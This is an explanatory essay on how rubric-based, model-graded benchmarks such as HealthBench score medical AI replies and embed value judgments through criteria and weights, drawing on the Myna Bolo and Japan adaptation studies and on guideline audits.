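# Model-graded and rubric-based evaluations as carriers of value judgments

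## How a rubric and a judge model produce a score

Model-graded evaluation is a method of testing AI systems in which one language model grades another's answers. In the rubric-based version, the grading model judges whether an answer meets each criterion on a written list, and a short program turns those judgments into a score. Developers use the method for tasks where a good answer runs to several paragraphs and no single wording is right, such as medical advice, legal analysis and office documents. They publish the scores to compare models, and some also train models to raise them. The score is partly a measurement, but it also depends on someone's decisions about which criteria to include and how many points each is worth, and facts alone do not settle those decisions.

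A multiple-choice exam is much easier to mark, because code can check whether the model picked the correct option. Medical AI testing long relied on such exams, but by 2025 many of them could no longer be used to distinguish between good models. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, observed in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were scoring close to 100%. The format also leaves out much of a clinician's job. Patients don't supply a list of possible answers, and a useful reply has to notice what they left out, ask about it, and admit any uncertainty. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for looking beyond exams in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, although the clinical assistant they built at the company Synduct had scored 95.4% on US licensing questions.

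Replies to real people are hard to grade automatically because two excellent replies may share hardly a sentence, so comparing a reply with a reference answer would penalize it for its wording. Physicians could grade the replies, but a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) may hold thousands of tasks, and they would have to read a new set of replies for every new model. Asking a language model for an overall mark out of ten is cheaper, but nobody can tell from the mark why a reply received it.

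A rubric breaks that overall mark into pieces. The term comes from educational testing. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, their survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. They say the criteria are written in plain language, have a stated relation to one another, divide into independent units, and allow different evaluators to check them and get the same result. In the form that matters most here, an answer either meets a criterion or does not. Each criterion has a weight, which is the number of points it adds when met, or subtracts if it describes a fault. The rubric author, a person or sometimes a model, writes the criteria and sets the weights. The judge model, also called a grader or a verifier, is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

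### HealthBench, step by step

The best-known rubric benchmark in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practiced across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It consists of 5,000 health conversations, which range from a single message to several turns. Each ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the next reply.

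Physicians wrote HealthBench's standards, but most of its conversations were Model-generated. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark whose designers compared it closely with HealthBench, describes them this way. OpenAI added prompts from adversarial testers and prompts seeded from searches, then filtered the full set for quality, so the conversations can fairly be called realistic but not real.

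Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria per rubric and 48,562 criteria across the benchmark. Criterion weights run from -10 to +10. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one conversation, from a 39-year-old emergency physician who has noticed cardiac arrests on the unit rise to around 15 a month. The rubric for that conversation has ten criteria, some for what the reply must include and others for what it must avoid.

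OpenAI also assigned every criterion to one of five axes and every conversation to one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a UK government version of the test, gives the axes' shares: completeness 39%, accuracy 33%, context awareness 16%, communication quality 8% and instruction following 4%. The largest themes are global health (1,097 conversations) and responding under uncertainty (1,071); emergency referrals account for 482. Because the headline score is a plain average over conversations, global health counts for more than twice as much as emergency referrals. That ratio may be sensible, but it is a choice about importance made through the composition of the dataset, where few readers of a leaderboard would look for it.

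Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, recur across many conversations and cover general behavior, such as putting an emergency referral early and clearly in the reply. OpenAI attached a consensus criterion to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was relevant. The HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positively weighted consensus criterion. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations on which leading models did badly at the time of release.

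After the model under test writes its reply, a program sends the judge model (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own setup) the whole conversation and a single criterion, and asks whether the reply meets that criterion. The program repeats this for every criterion, so one reply can take ten to twenty calls to the judge. The judge doesn't have to rate the reply as a whole, because the overall score is calculated from its verdicts on each criterion.

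Not everyone who runs HealthBench uses the same judge. Inspect Evals, whose latest logged change dates from February 2026, lists GPT-4o-mini as the default. Its maintainers tried three judge models against the physicians' own gradings, found no statistically significant difference, and kept GPT-4o-mini "despite it being outdated". On the full benchmark, their setup gave GPT-4o a score of 0.32, the same as OpenAI's figure, but it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, where OpenAI had reported 0.16. On HealthBench Hard, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.205, where OpenAI had reported 0.02. The Hard run used only 250 conversations, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but readers still need to know which judge produced a HealthBench score.

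### From verdicts to a number

The score for one reply is the net points it earned divided by the positive points available. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets the calculation out in symbols. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

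Faults appear in the top line only. A perfect reply meets every positive criterion, commits no fault, and scores 1.

Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight since this morning. Here is how two replies score on a four-criterion rubric invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | +8 | met | not met |
| Asks about duration and history | +5 | not met | met |
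| Uses plain language | +3 | met | met |
| States a diagnosis as certain | -6 | met | not met |
| Net points | | 5 | 8 |
| Score | | 5/16 = 31% | 8/16 = 50% |

An answer loses points when it meets a criterion that describes a fault, as Answer A does by stating a diagnosis as certain. Answer A gains 8 points for the emergency warning and 3 for plain language, loses 6 for the false certainty, and ends with 5 of a possible 16. Answer B wins with 8 points because it asks good questions in plain language and commits no listed fault, even though it never tells a person with chest tightness when to go to the hospital.

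This scoring is compensatory, meaning that points earned on one criterion can make up for failure on another. The formula doesn't mark any criterion as indispensable, so a rubric author who wants the emergency warning to dominate the score has to give it a large enough weight.

A reply can also score below zero. In a case from HealthBench Hard that Ravichandran and colleagues work through, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient with a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. They list four criteria: calling for emergency help in the first sentence or two (+10), failing to direct the user to emergency help (-10), mentioning fluid resuscitation (+7), and giving specific dosing for factor replacement (+8). Their assistant recommended fluids and discussed factor replacement, but it gave no dose and never mentioned calling for help. It therefore earned 7 minus 10, or -3 points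 out of a possible 25, a score of -12%. That single omission lowered the total by 20 points because the rubric both rewards the call for help and penalizes its absence.

Implementations treat the -12% differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* and Inspect Evals leave individual scores negative and restrict only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* presents as the official protocol. Averaging the hemophilia reply with one that scored 50% gives 25% under the first method and 19% under the second. Under the first method, a dangerous answer lowers the average no more than a useless one does.

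### Where the value judgments are

A value judgment here is a decision about what is good, acceptable or more important when facts alone do not settle the question. The chest-tightness rubric also contains facts, such as that chest tightness can be a sign of a heart attack. Whether Answer A tells the user when to seek emergency care is almost entirely a matter of reading the answer.

The weights, however, are open to dispute. Someone who regards a missed heart attack as the worst outcome will think Answer A is the better reply and the rubric is badly built. Others may accept the ranking because they think false certainty does more damage, since a person who has just received a confident diagnosis may stop looking for help. Evidence on how patients behave after each kind of reply would narrow the dispute but not end it, because the two sides would still have to decide how many needless trips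 to the emergency room one caught heart attack is worth. The -6 penalty implies an answer to that question, though the rubric doesn't state it. Any penalty smaller than 3 would have put Answer A ahead.

The list of criteria involves choices of the same kind. This rubric gives a reply no points for being short, calming a frightened person, or asking whether the user can afford an ambulance. Even the criterion "uses plain language" leaves open which readers the language should be plain to.

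In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used three language models to classify the wording of the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative means roughly that the criterion evaluates instead of describing. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. This figure is uncertain, because the individual models' results ranged from 71% to 91% and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.43, where 1 is perfect). It also covers only the consensus criteria, which are general and concern behavior. The conversation-specific rubrics contain many criteria with a firmer basis in medical fact, such as "mentions fluid resuscitation".

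### HealthBench Professional and similar tests

In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a successor aimed at clinicians, alongside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. The benchmark's tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. This time the conversations came from clinicians. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and in some of those tasks the clinician was deliberately trying to make the model fail.

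*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a paper on a medical assistant from the company TietAI, gives the same formula, net points divided by positive points, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It also cites OpenAI's reference scores of 0.437 for replies written by physicians, 0.481 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. So an OpenAI model, applying criteria that OpenAI collected, scored an OpenAI product above human doctors. The result may well be right, but it shows only that the doctors did worse on these criteria, not that they gave worse care.

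These rubrics are much shorter than the earlier ones. *Position*, a paper by Kaul and Khurshid (2026) on how medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, reports 1,135 criteria across the 525 tasks, or about two per task. With so few criteria, one verdict from the judge can easily move a task's score by half.

HealthBench Professional also corrects for length, since a longer reply has more chances to mention whatever the rubric rewards. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjusted score as $s - c(\ell - 2000)$, where $s$ is the ordinary score, $\ell$ is the length of the reply in characters and $c$ is 0.0000294. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, one of 3,000 loses about three points out of a hundred, and one of 1,000 gains about three. KMed-31B, a medical model whose replies averaged around 4,400 characters, lost about seven points. The adjustment gives weight to the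 reader's time, and people chose both that weight and the 2,000-character reference point.

Smaller choices also affect the score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that 115 of the 525 tasks include a follow-up message from the user, but the standard testing code passed only the last message to their system. When they passed the whole conversation instead, the unchanged system's score under one judge rose from 0.610 to 0.660. They were testing their own product, which is a reason to discount their comparisons with rivals, but less of a reason to discount this comparison of the system with itself.

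HealthBench Professional is beginning to displace the original HealthBench for ranking the strongest models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, ran eight models on both and kept only the newer one because the original's scores no longer separated the models well enough. The scoring method has also spread. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents summarize clinical research, uses HealthBench's formula and its negative points. Outside clinical medicine, PRBench draws its criteria from legal and financial standards, *ProfBench* (2025) covers several professional fields, and CHI-Bench combines rubrics with automatic checks to grade health-care office work such as prior authorization for insurers.

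### The case for writing the standards down

Other scoring methods contain the same opinions as rubrics but make them harder to see. When a judge model gives a reply 7 out of 10 without a rubric, the score also depends on how it weighed the missing emergency warning against the false certainty, but nobody can find out the weights. The rubric lists them as +8 and -6. Two physicians who disagree about Answer A can point to the line they disagree about, and a hospital with other priorities can change the weight and run the test again.

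OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations, criteria and code, and outsiders have used them. Justin Norden, who runs the health AI company Qualified Health, welcomed the release in Fierce Healthcare because others could verify the work. Borgohain and Mariathas were able to sort the consensus criteria by type because the text was available. Kaul and Khurshid went through all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional and found that, of those about clinical facts or decisions, roughly 86% rested directly on a passage in a guideline or a similar authoritative document. They see this as a flaw because practicing clinicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in large studies, so they think the rubrics may capture what physicians write when asked to grade and miss what they do with patients. They would rather test medical claims against what happened to real patients, except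 on empathy, social norms and ethics, where they write that people are "the ultimate arbiters". Because no outcome database will supply criteria on those subjects, someone has to write them, and it is better that the public can read them.

Publishing a rubric doesn't explain its weights. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that generates its rubrics from medical guidelines, points out that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted each item, but the benchmark gives no rationale for ranking one element above another. The objection is sound, though nobody could have raised it against an unexplained 7 out of 10. Anyone can look up that calling for help is worth 10 points in the hemophilia case and the correct dose 8, but the published rubric doesn't explain why or show whether another physician would have reversed the two weights.

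## Whose standards the criteria express

Another physician might well have given the correct dose more weight than the call for help, or left one of them off the list. People settle what counts as a good answer before a judge model reads any reply, when they decide which questions to ask, who will write the criteria, and which medical authorities those writers should follow.

HealthBench's physicians shaped its questions as well as its rubrics. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, the physicians listed the inputs from which a language model wrote most of the conversations. They came from 26 specialties and 60 countries, but most of the questions still reflect physicians' ideas of what a user might ask.

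The people who wrote HealthBench's criteria have practiced in sixty countries between them, but each has usually practiced in only one or two. Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench as globally framed and written in English, and say it doesn't cover guidelines specific to China. They also note that OpenAI didn't report how many of the conversations are in each language, or how many involve professionals rather than the public.

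Other researchers have started with questions from users. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. Experts still rated the answers, using 11 measures on a subset of 524 question-and-answer pairs. But everyone involved knew which country's clinics, drugs and prices the questions were about, whereas a HealthBench author often had to guess.

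### What a list of criteria leaves out

Teachers were arguing about rubrics long before anyone used them to evaluate language models. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking university work. In analytic grading, the marker judges each preset criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In holistic grading, the marker forms a view of the whole piece and then gives reasons for it. HealthBench is a very pure form of analytic grading.

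Sadler objects that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for marking essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 by pooling such lists and could have added more. Markers therefore find some essays brilliant even though they don't excel on every listed criterion, and others mediocre even though they do well on the list. Sometimes a marker knows exactly what made the difference, but it isn't on the list, and the rules forbid using it because the students were told which criteria would count. According to Sadler, markers commonly respond by adjusting the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression. His evidence is conversations with academics, so he can't say how often this happens.

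A judge model in HealthBench rules on one criterion at a time, so it can't adjust a score for anything the rubric author forgot to include. Its scores therefore follow the rubric more closely than a tired human grader's would.

Sadler proposes a demanding test, under which a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding piece of work that falls short on some of them, or a poor one that is strong on all of them. He exempts tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical design that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. Some medical questions, such as a request for a standard dose, come close to that. HealthBench also has a separate rubric for each conversation, which should leave out less than one list applied to a whole class of essays. The tests of HealthBench outside the United States offer some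 evidence of how much less.

*What We Really Value* (Broad, 2003) traces the standard writing rubric to a 1961 Educational Testing Service study. Fifty-three readers from six fields graded 300 student papers on a nine-grade scale, without a shared list of criteria. They agreed so little that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine grades. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings, and a statistical analysis reduced these to five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Broad thinks the researchers discovered what educated readers value in writing, then gave most of it up to make graders agree. In his own study of a university writing program, he found 89 distinct criteria in use.

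Broad acknowledges that rubrics did a great deal of good. They made it respectable and affordable to grade students' actual writing when the alternative was a multiple-choice grammar test, and they gave students a public standard they could hold their graders to. He objects that programs rarely investigate what their teachers value before writing the rubric. Usually an administrator drafts it and a committee approves it. The figure of 89 has little bearing on medicine, since an essay can be good in more ways than a reply about chest pain can. But a hospital that adopts somebody else's rubric is in much the same position as a teacher who is handed the committee's.

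### The Myna Bolo study

Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot developed by the Indian nonprofit Myna Mahila Foundation, answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. Dey and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot on HealthBench and concluded in *Beyond the Rubric* that the benchmark's rubrics gave good answers lower scores because they were suited to an Indian context.

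The study used GPT-4 to find 637 HealthBench conversations on sexual and reproductive health, and two reviewers checked the results. It kept only the 330 that consisted of a single user message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these and returned a "could not respond" message for the other 86, some of which named places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany, or needed specialist knowledge such as diagnostic codes. HealthBench's automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly.

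The two reviewers next read the answers to find out why. Both are native Hindi speakers, one with a background in public health and the other with training in reproductive health. Both co-authored the paper, and the nonprofit that checked their themes makes the chatbot. Dey and colleagues present seven cases, but they don't count how many of the 244 answers the rubrics misgraded or give an average score. The study therefore shows that a certain kind of error exists, but not how common it is. The cases are detailed enough to check, and they vary in strength.

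The clearest example concerns the cost of an intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a clinician places in the womb. A user asked what insertion costs, whether patients pay for it themselves, and what the side effects are. Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals insert IUDs for free, that private doctors set their own fees, and that the device costs about 150 to 300 rupees at a pharmacy. It also listed side effects. To meet the criterion, a reply must say that insurance often covers IUDs fully as preventive care, and that without insurance the cost can reach $1,300, or unusually $3,500. Nothing in the question places the user in the United States, and this information would not help a woman in Mumbai.

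Another user asks whether she can breastfeed in public and what the laws are. Myna Bolo answered that India has no specific law against it, that people generally accept it, and that a shawl can give some privacy. The answer failed a criterion that requires mentioning that breastfeeding in public is protected "at least in the US". Whoever wrote it evidently had an American reader in mind. But the user didn't say where she lived, and an answer about Indian law wouldn't help someone in Texas either. Myna Bolo's developers know that their users live in Mumbai, but the judge model didn't have that information. Part of the low score therefore comes from testing a chatbot built for one city with questions that don't specify a location.

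Rubric authors can handle a missing location in other ways. For a question about the price of in vitro fertilization (IVF), the criterion requires estimates for America, the UK, Europe, Asia and Africa. Dey and colleagues object to this one too, because Myna Bolo gave a range in rupees and lost the points. But the author was plainly trying to serve users everywhere, rather than assuming an American one. An answer that meets the criterion is long, and most of its figures are irrelevant to any one reader. An author could also have rewarded a reply for asking where the user lives.

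The fish case is more mixed than Dey and colleagues suggest. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu, katla and pomfret, along with salmon and sardines, and advised cooking them well. The criterion requires a list of the highest-mercury fish to avoid: king mackerel, marlin, orange roughy, shark, swordfish, tilefish and bigeye tuna. Dey and colleagues call these largely US-market examples. Some of them may be, but people eat shark and swordfish in many countries, and mercury harms a fetus in all of them. A better criterion would require high-mercury fish that the user is likely to find on sale, but Myna Bolo's answer would have failed that one too, because it named no fish to avoid.

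In the case on postpartum depression, the rubric may be right. A 28-year-old who gave birth two weeks ago writes that she feels depressed, cries every day and can't sleep well. She doesn't know how to find therapy or whether she can see a doctor, and she asks for medicines, "maybe herbal", and home remedies. Myna Bolo replies that these feelings are normal after having a baby. It suggests talking to family, warm turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings don't go away. The criterion calls for examples of prescription drugs, such as sertraline, a common antidepressant, or the newer brexanolone and zuranolone.

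Dey and colleagues reply that these drugs are not available in India, at least without a prescription, and that the chatbot's designers had told it to leave medication to doctors. But sertraline needs a prescription in the United States too, so the two countries hardly differ on this point. Telling someone that effective medicines exist and that a doctor can prescribe them is also very different from prescribing them. The woman asked about medicines, but the chatbot suggested tea and didn't tell her that her condition may be a treatable illness. It also didn't mention any warning signs that would mean she needs help at once. One can fault the criterion for its choice of newer drugs, which may be hard to get outside the US, and still think the answer deserved to lose points.

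A low score from a foreign rubric can reflect either poor medical quality or poor local fit. Dey and colleagues found HealthBench useful for showing where Myna Bolo underperforms. They would keep it as the core of the evaluation and add checks that account for region and date, so that an answer valid where the user lives gets credit.

### How much would have to change for Japan

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, reviewed all 5,000 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, each conversation with its full rubric and asked it to choose one of three categories. "Directly applicable" covers material based on medical principles that hold everywhere. "Applicable with adjustments" covers material that is sound in principle but has details, such as a hotline number, that need replacing. "Inapplicable"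 covers material that doesn't fit Japan's laws, health system or clinical guidelines at all.

| Category | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

The two columns differ greatly. Patients in Japan and elsewhere ask about much the same things, but by this count three-fifths of the standards for answering their questions would need changes. Hisada and colleagues consider this contrast their most important finding.

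The share of individual criteria that don't fit Japan could be far below 60%, however. They describe the right-hand column as rubric criteria, but it adds up to 5,000, and HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. Gemini evidently gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric, so a single dollar price could be enough to move a rubric into the middle row. If only 8% of criteria needed adjusting and they were scattered at random, about 60% of rubrics with 11 criteria would contain at least one of them. No Japanese medical expert checked Gemini's labels, either.

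Some of the mismatch also arose because Hisada and colleagues translated every conversation into Japanese but kept the original English criteria. The details they list for replacement include American and Russian suicide hotline numbers. A Russian number may have been right for the original user, who became a Japanese user only through the translation.

Hisada and colleagues give an example of a conflict that replacing details can't fix. A user with psoriasis can't afford to go back to the clinic, and a criterion checks whether the reply distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a potent steroid, on the scalp from longer supervised use. Clobetasol is prescription-only in Japan, so the researchers regard the advice as dangerous there. The criterion seems to come from a physician who would rather give a patient without money some safe limits than repeat the advice to see a doctor.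 Whether that is the better choice depends a good deal on how hard it is to see a doctor.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 overall when it answered in Japanese, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI had reported for English. A drop this small may suggest that most of the rubrics aren't badly wrong for Japan, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model trained heavily on English text may give Western advice in Japanese and collect the points for it. In one case GPT-4.1 did adapt its advice, recommending tofu, natto (fermented soybeans), fish and lean meat to a person newly diagnosed with diabetes. It failed a criterion whose examples included tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, but the judge also noted that the reply never advised eating more protein to stay full, which was the medical point of the criterion. The criterion therefore combines a local mismatch with a real omission, and the score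 doesn't separate them.

LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model, scored far lower, at -0.062 overall. Hisada and colleagues attributed this mainly to answers that lacked detail. When a user with sickle cell anemia asked about pain relief, the model named two common painkillers but gave no doses and left out danger signs such as chest pain and fever, omissions that would matter in any country.

### Expert opinion or clinical guidelines

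One way to make criteria depend less on who wrote them is to base them on stronger evidence than a physician's opinion. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against HealthBench. Its title refers to the ranking used in evidence-based medicine, which places systematic reviews of good trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. The paper argues that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks turning regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into a standard. The risk is greatest in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may differ from those known to the physicians who wrote the criteria. The paper also finds that HealthBench's coverage of neglected tropical diseases is sparse.

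Mutisya and colleagues want each criterion linked to a specific version of a clinical practice guideline, a document in which a professional society or health authority sets out how to manage a condition. They would give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, using GRADE, an established system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. They would also allow overrides where the local context calls for them.

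The best evidence on how far HealthBench-style criteria already follow guidelines is Kaul and Khurshid's audit of HealthBench Professional. Their figure of roughly 86% is based on this breakdown of its 1,135 criteria.

| Result of the audit | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline has nothing on the point | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 |
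| The guideline reports no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical (formatting, for example) | 150 |

Excluding the 150 non-clinical criteria, 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) have support. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, sorted the criteria. Kaul and Khurshid checked its work by hand and lowered their figure to 86% to allow for errors.

This answers a good part of the objection, at least for HealthBench Professional. The physicians who wrote these criteria mostly wrote what the guidelines recommend, whether or not they had them open at the time, rather than recording personal habits. But Mutisya and colleagues were writing about the original HealthBench, which has over forty times as many criteria and includes many questions from members of the public, so the 86% may not apply there.

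The audit also does not resolve most of their regional complaint. It checked whether a guideline passage supports each criterion, and a criterion can pass that test even if the guideline was written for patients in another country. In the 28 contradictions, the physician may have been wrong or may have known of evidence newer than the guideline. A guideline that recommends calling for emergency help also gives no reason to make that worth 10 points instead of 7. Linking criteria to guidelines would help by making these choices visible, but somebody would still have to pick the guideline and set the weight.

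Kaul and Khurshid's more basic objection is that an answer can agree with a guideline without making patients better. This applies to Mutisya and colleagues' remedy as much as to HealthBench. Guidelines set generic professional standards. Committees take years to write them, seldom update them, and have to keep the decision trees simple enough for people to follow. Kaul and Khurshid compare the situation with medical research in the 1990s, when reformers complained that trials measured blood chemistry instead of whether patients lived longer.

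They illustrate the gap with a published case. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, low potassium, an unsteady gait and trouble keeping up with her pills. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug, and furosemide, which removes fluid. Her physician realized that the diltiazem was causing the swelling and that the furosemide prescribed to treat it was worsening her potassium deficiency. The physician replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide, and changed another drug to a once-daily version, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. A rubric author working from the heart failure guideline could easily have given that plan a high score.

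One case can't show how often this happens, and Kaul and Khurshid chose it to make their point. It also doesn't fully support that point, because ChatGPT for Clinicians, which drew on guidelines and drug labels for the same patient, recommended stopping the diltiazem and warned against raising the furosemide aggressively, although it missed how the two problems were connected. Still, the distinction is sound. A rubric full of guideline-backed criteria measures whether a model gives the standard advice, which is probably what one wants for most patients, but it gives little credit for noticing that this patient is an exception.

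Kaul and Khurshid would test treatment advice against the results of randomized trials where these exist, and against patient records where they don't. That would settle some questions the rubric's author now decides, such as which drug prevents more deaths, but not others. The woman's physician treated a simpler daily routine as a goal in its own right, and no trial can determine how much survival a simpler routine is worth to her.

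### The patient's view

Patients were largely absent from the making of both benchmarks. Clinicians produced most of the questions, as well as the criteria. Kaul and Khurshid leave empathy and social norms to human judgment, so it matters which humans judge them.

Dey and colleagues noticed the absence in the questions as well as the criteria. One question they put to Myna Bolo was about the official US guidelines on preventing HIV after a needlestick injury, which is something a nurse would ask. In another, a user writes "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo took 48 to mean hours, which was reasonable for a service aimed at women before menopause. Either reading is possible, but the criterion's author decided that 48 was the user's age and required an explanation of bleeding around menopause.

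Dey and colleagues also found that the model answers in HealthBench were often very long and read like guidelines, with some running to several hundred words. In their own work with communities in India, users, many of whom have limited literacy, repeatedly preferred a short reply with clear next steps and warning signs. Dey and colleagues mention this research only in passing, and it concerns one group of users. But patients have at least as good a claim as physicians to decide how long an answer should be. HealthBench has nearly five times as many criteria on completeness as on communication quality, and a panel of patients might have divided the list quite differently.

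Patients know what they can afford, what they would be ashamed to be asked, and how much they will read while frightened. A rubric can contain criteria on all of these, but physicians writing one alone have to guess at them. Patients still couldn't replace physicians as authors, because few patients can tell whether a dose is correct or which symptoms are dangerous.

### When a model company owns the benchmark

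OpenAI chose the tasks, recruited the physicians and set the scoring rules for both benchmarks. It also sells models that people compare using these benchmarks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco point out that a conflict of interest can arise when a benchmark's provider is also a vendor.

A company's tests can favor its own products even if nobody rigs the criteria, because the company writes tests for the tasks it thinks are important and builds its products for those same tasks. A high score may partly reflect a shared idea within the company of what a good answer looks like. A competitor with a different idea, for example that a clinical assistant should be brief and send more questions back to the doctor, would start at a disadvantage even if its product served patients equally well.

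Publication is a partial safeguard. It made Kaul and Khurshid's audit possible, and it let Cruz and Rey-Blanco enter their own system, which scored 0.627 against 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They estimate that the difference is within the range of chance, and they had revised their system repeatedly while testing it on the same 525 tasks. They also have a product to promote. Their result does suggest that OpenAI hadn't written criteria that only OpenAI could meet, but it has no bearing on whether the criteria were the right ones.

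*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes framework authority, the power to set an evaluation's rules, metrics and automated scorers, from content authority, the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. Its main evidence comes from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. No document records Kenya running a model.

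By that distinction, HealthBench's physicians had considerable content authority because they wrote the criteria. OpenAI had framework authority because it decided that criteria would carry points, that strength on one could make up for failure on another, and that a GPT model would judge whether replies met them. A physician from Nairobi could write a criterion about malaria but couldn't decide that a reply that misses malaria scores zero.

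Adan and colleagues count the critique by Mutisya and colleagues among the few documented cases in which African researchers held full framework authority. The critique didn't require running any models, but putting a rival benchmark into use would. A single pass through HealthBench, for example, takes about 48,000 calls to a judge model, one for each criterion. Among the twelve projects, those that controlled an evaluation's design but not its computing, funding and model access had at most partial independence.

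## How conflicts between criteria are settled

HealthBench adds up points, so its weights determine how much meeting one criterion makes up for missing another. In the chest-tightness rubric, the emergency warning is worth 8 points, the same as asking about duration and history (5) and using plain language (3) combined. On these three criteria, a response that gives only the warning scores the same as one that does only the other two, though the rubric author may never have considered whether that is a fair trade.

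Answer A gave the emergency warning and stated a diagnosis as certain. Answer B did neither and won by 8 points to 5. If the author cuts the penalty for a certain diagnosis from 6 points to 2, Answer A scores 9 of the 16 available points and wins. If the author makes emergency advice compulsory, Answer B fails, however good its questions are. Neither change alters the replies or the judge's verdicts on each criterion.

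The table compares five possible scoring rules. The last two count avoiding a certain diagnosis as a criterion that an answer can meet.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 31% | 50% | B |
| Penalty cut from 6 to 2 | 56% | 50% | A |
| Original weights, emergency advice compulsory | 31% | fails | A |
| Equal weights, at least 3 of 4 criteria to pass | 2 met, fails | 3 met, passes | B |
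| All four criteria compulsory | fails | fails | neither |

An author can try to make a criterion compulsory through weights alone. The emergency warning would then need to be worth more than 14 points, because the other criteria together can change the total by 14. Even if it were worth 15, an answer without the warning could score 8 out of 23, or 35%, and that score would count toward the model's average. HealthBench's maximum weight is 10, though an answer can lose 20 points for one omission if the rubric counts it twice, as the hemophilia rubric does.

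There is a good argument for letting points earned on one criterion offset points lost on another. Few replies meet every criterion, and a rule that fails every imperfect reply can't show that a model has improved. The argument is much weaker when a single omission could kill someone, because plain language doesn't make up for failing to recognize a heart attack.

### A minimum number of criteria

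Zheng and colleagues object to averages because an answer can collect scattered points while leaving out safety checks, key decisions or follow-up. Their benchmark, ClinConsensus, therefore has a threshold. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, and an answer earns nothing until it meets 10 of them. An answer that meets $s$ criteria gets a score of

$$\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}.$$

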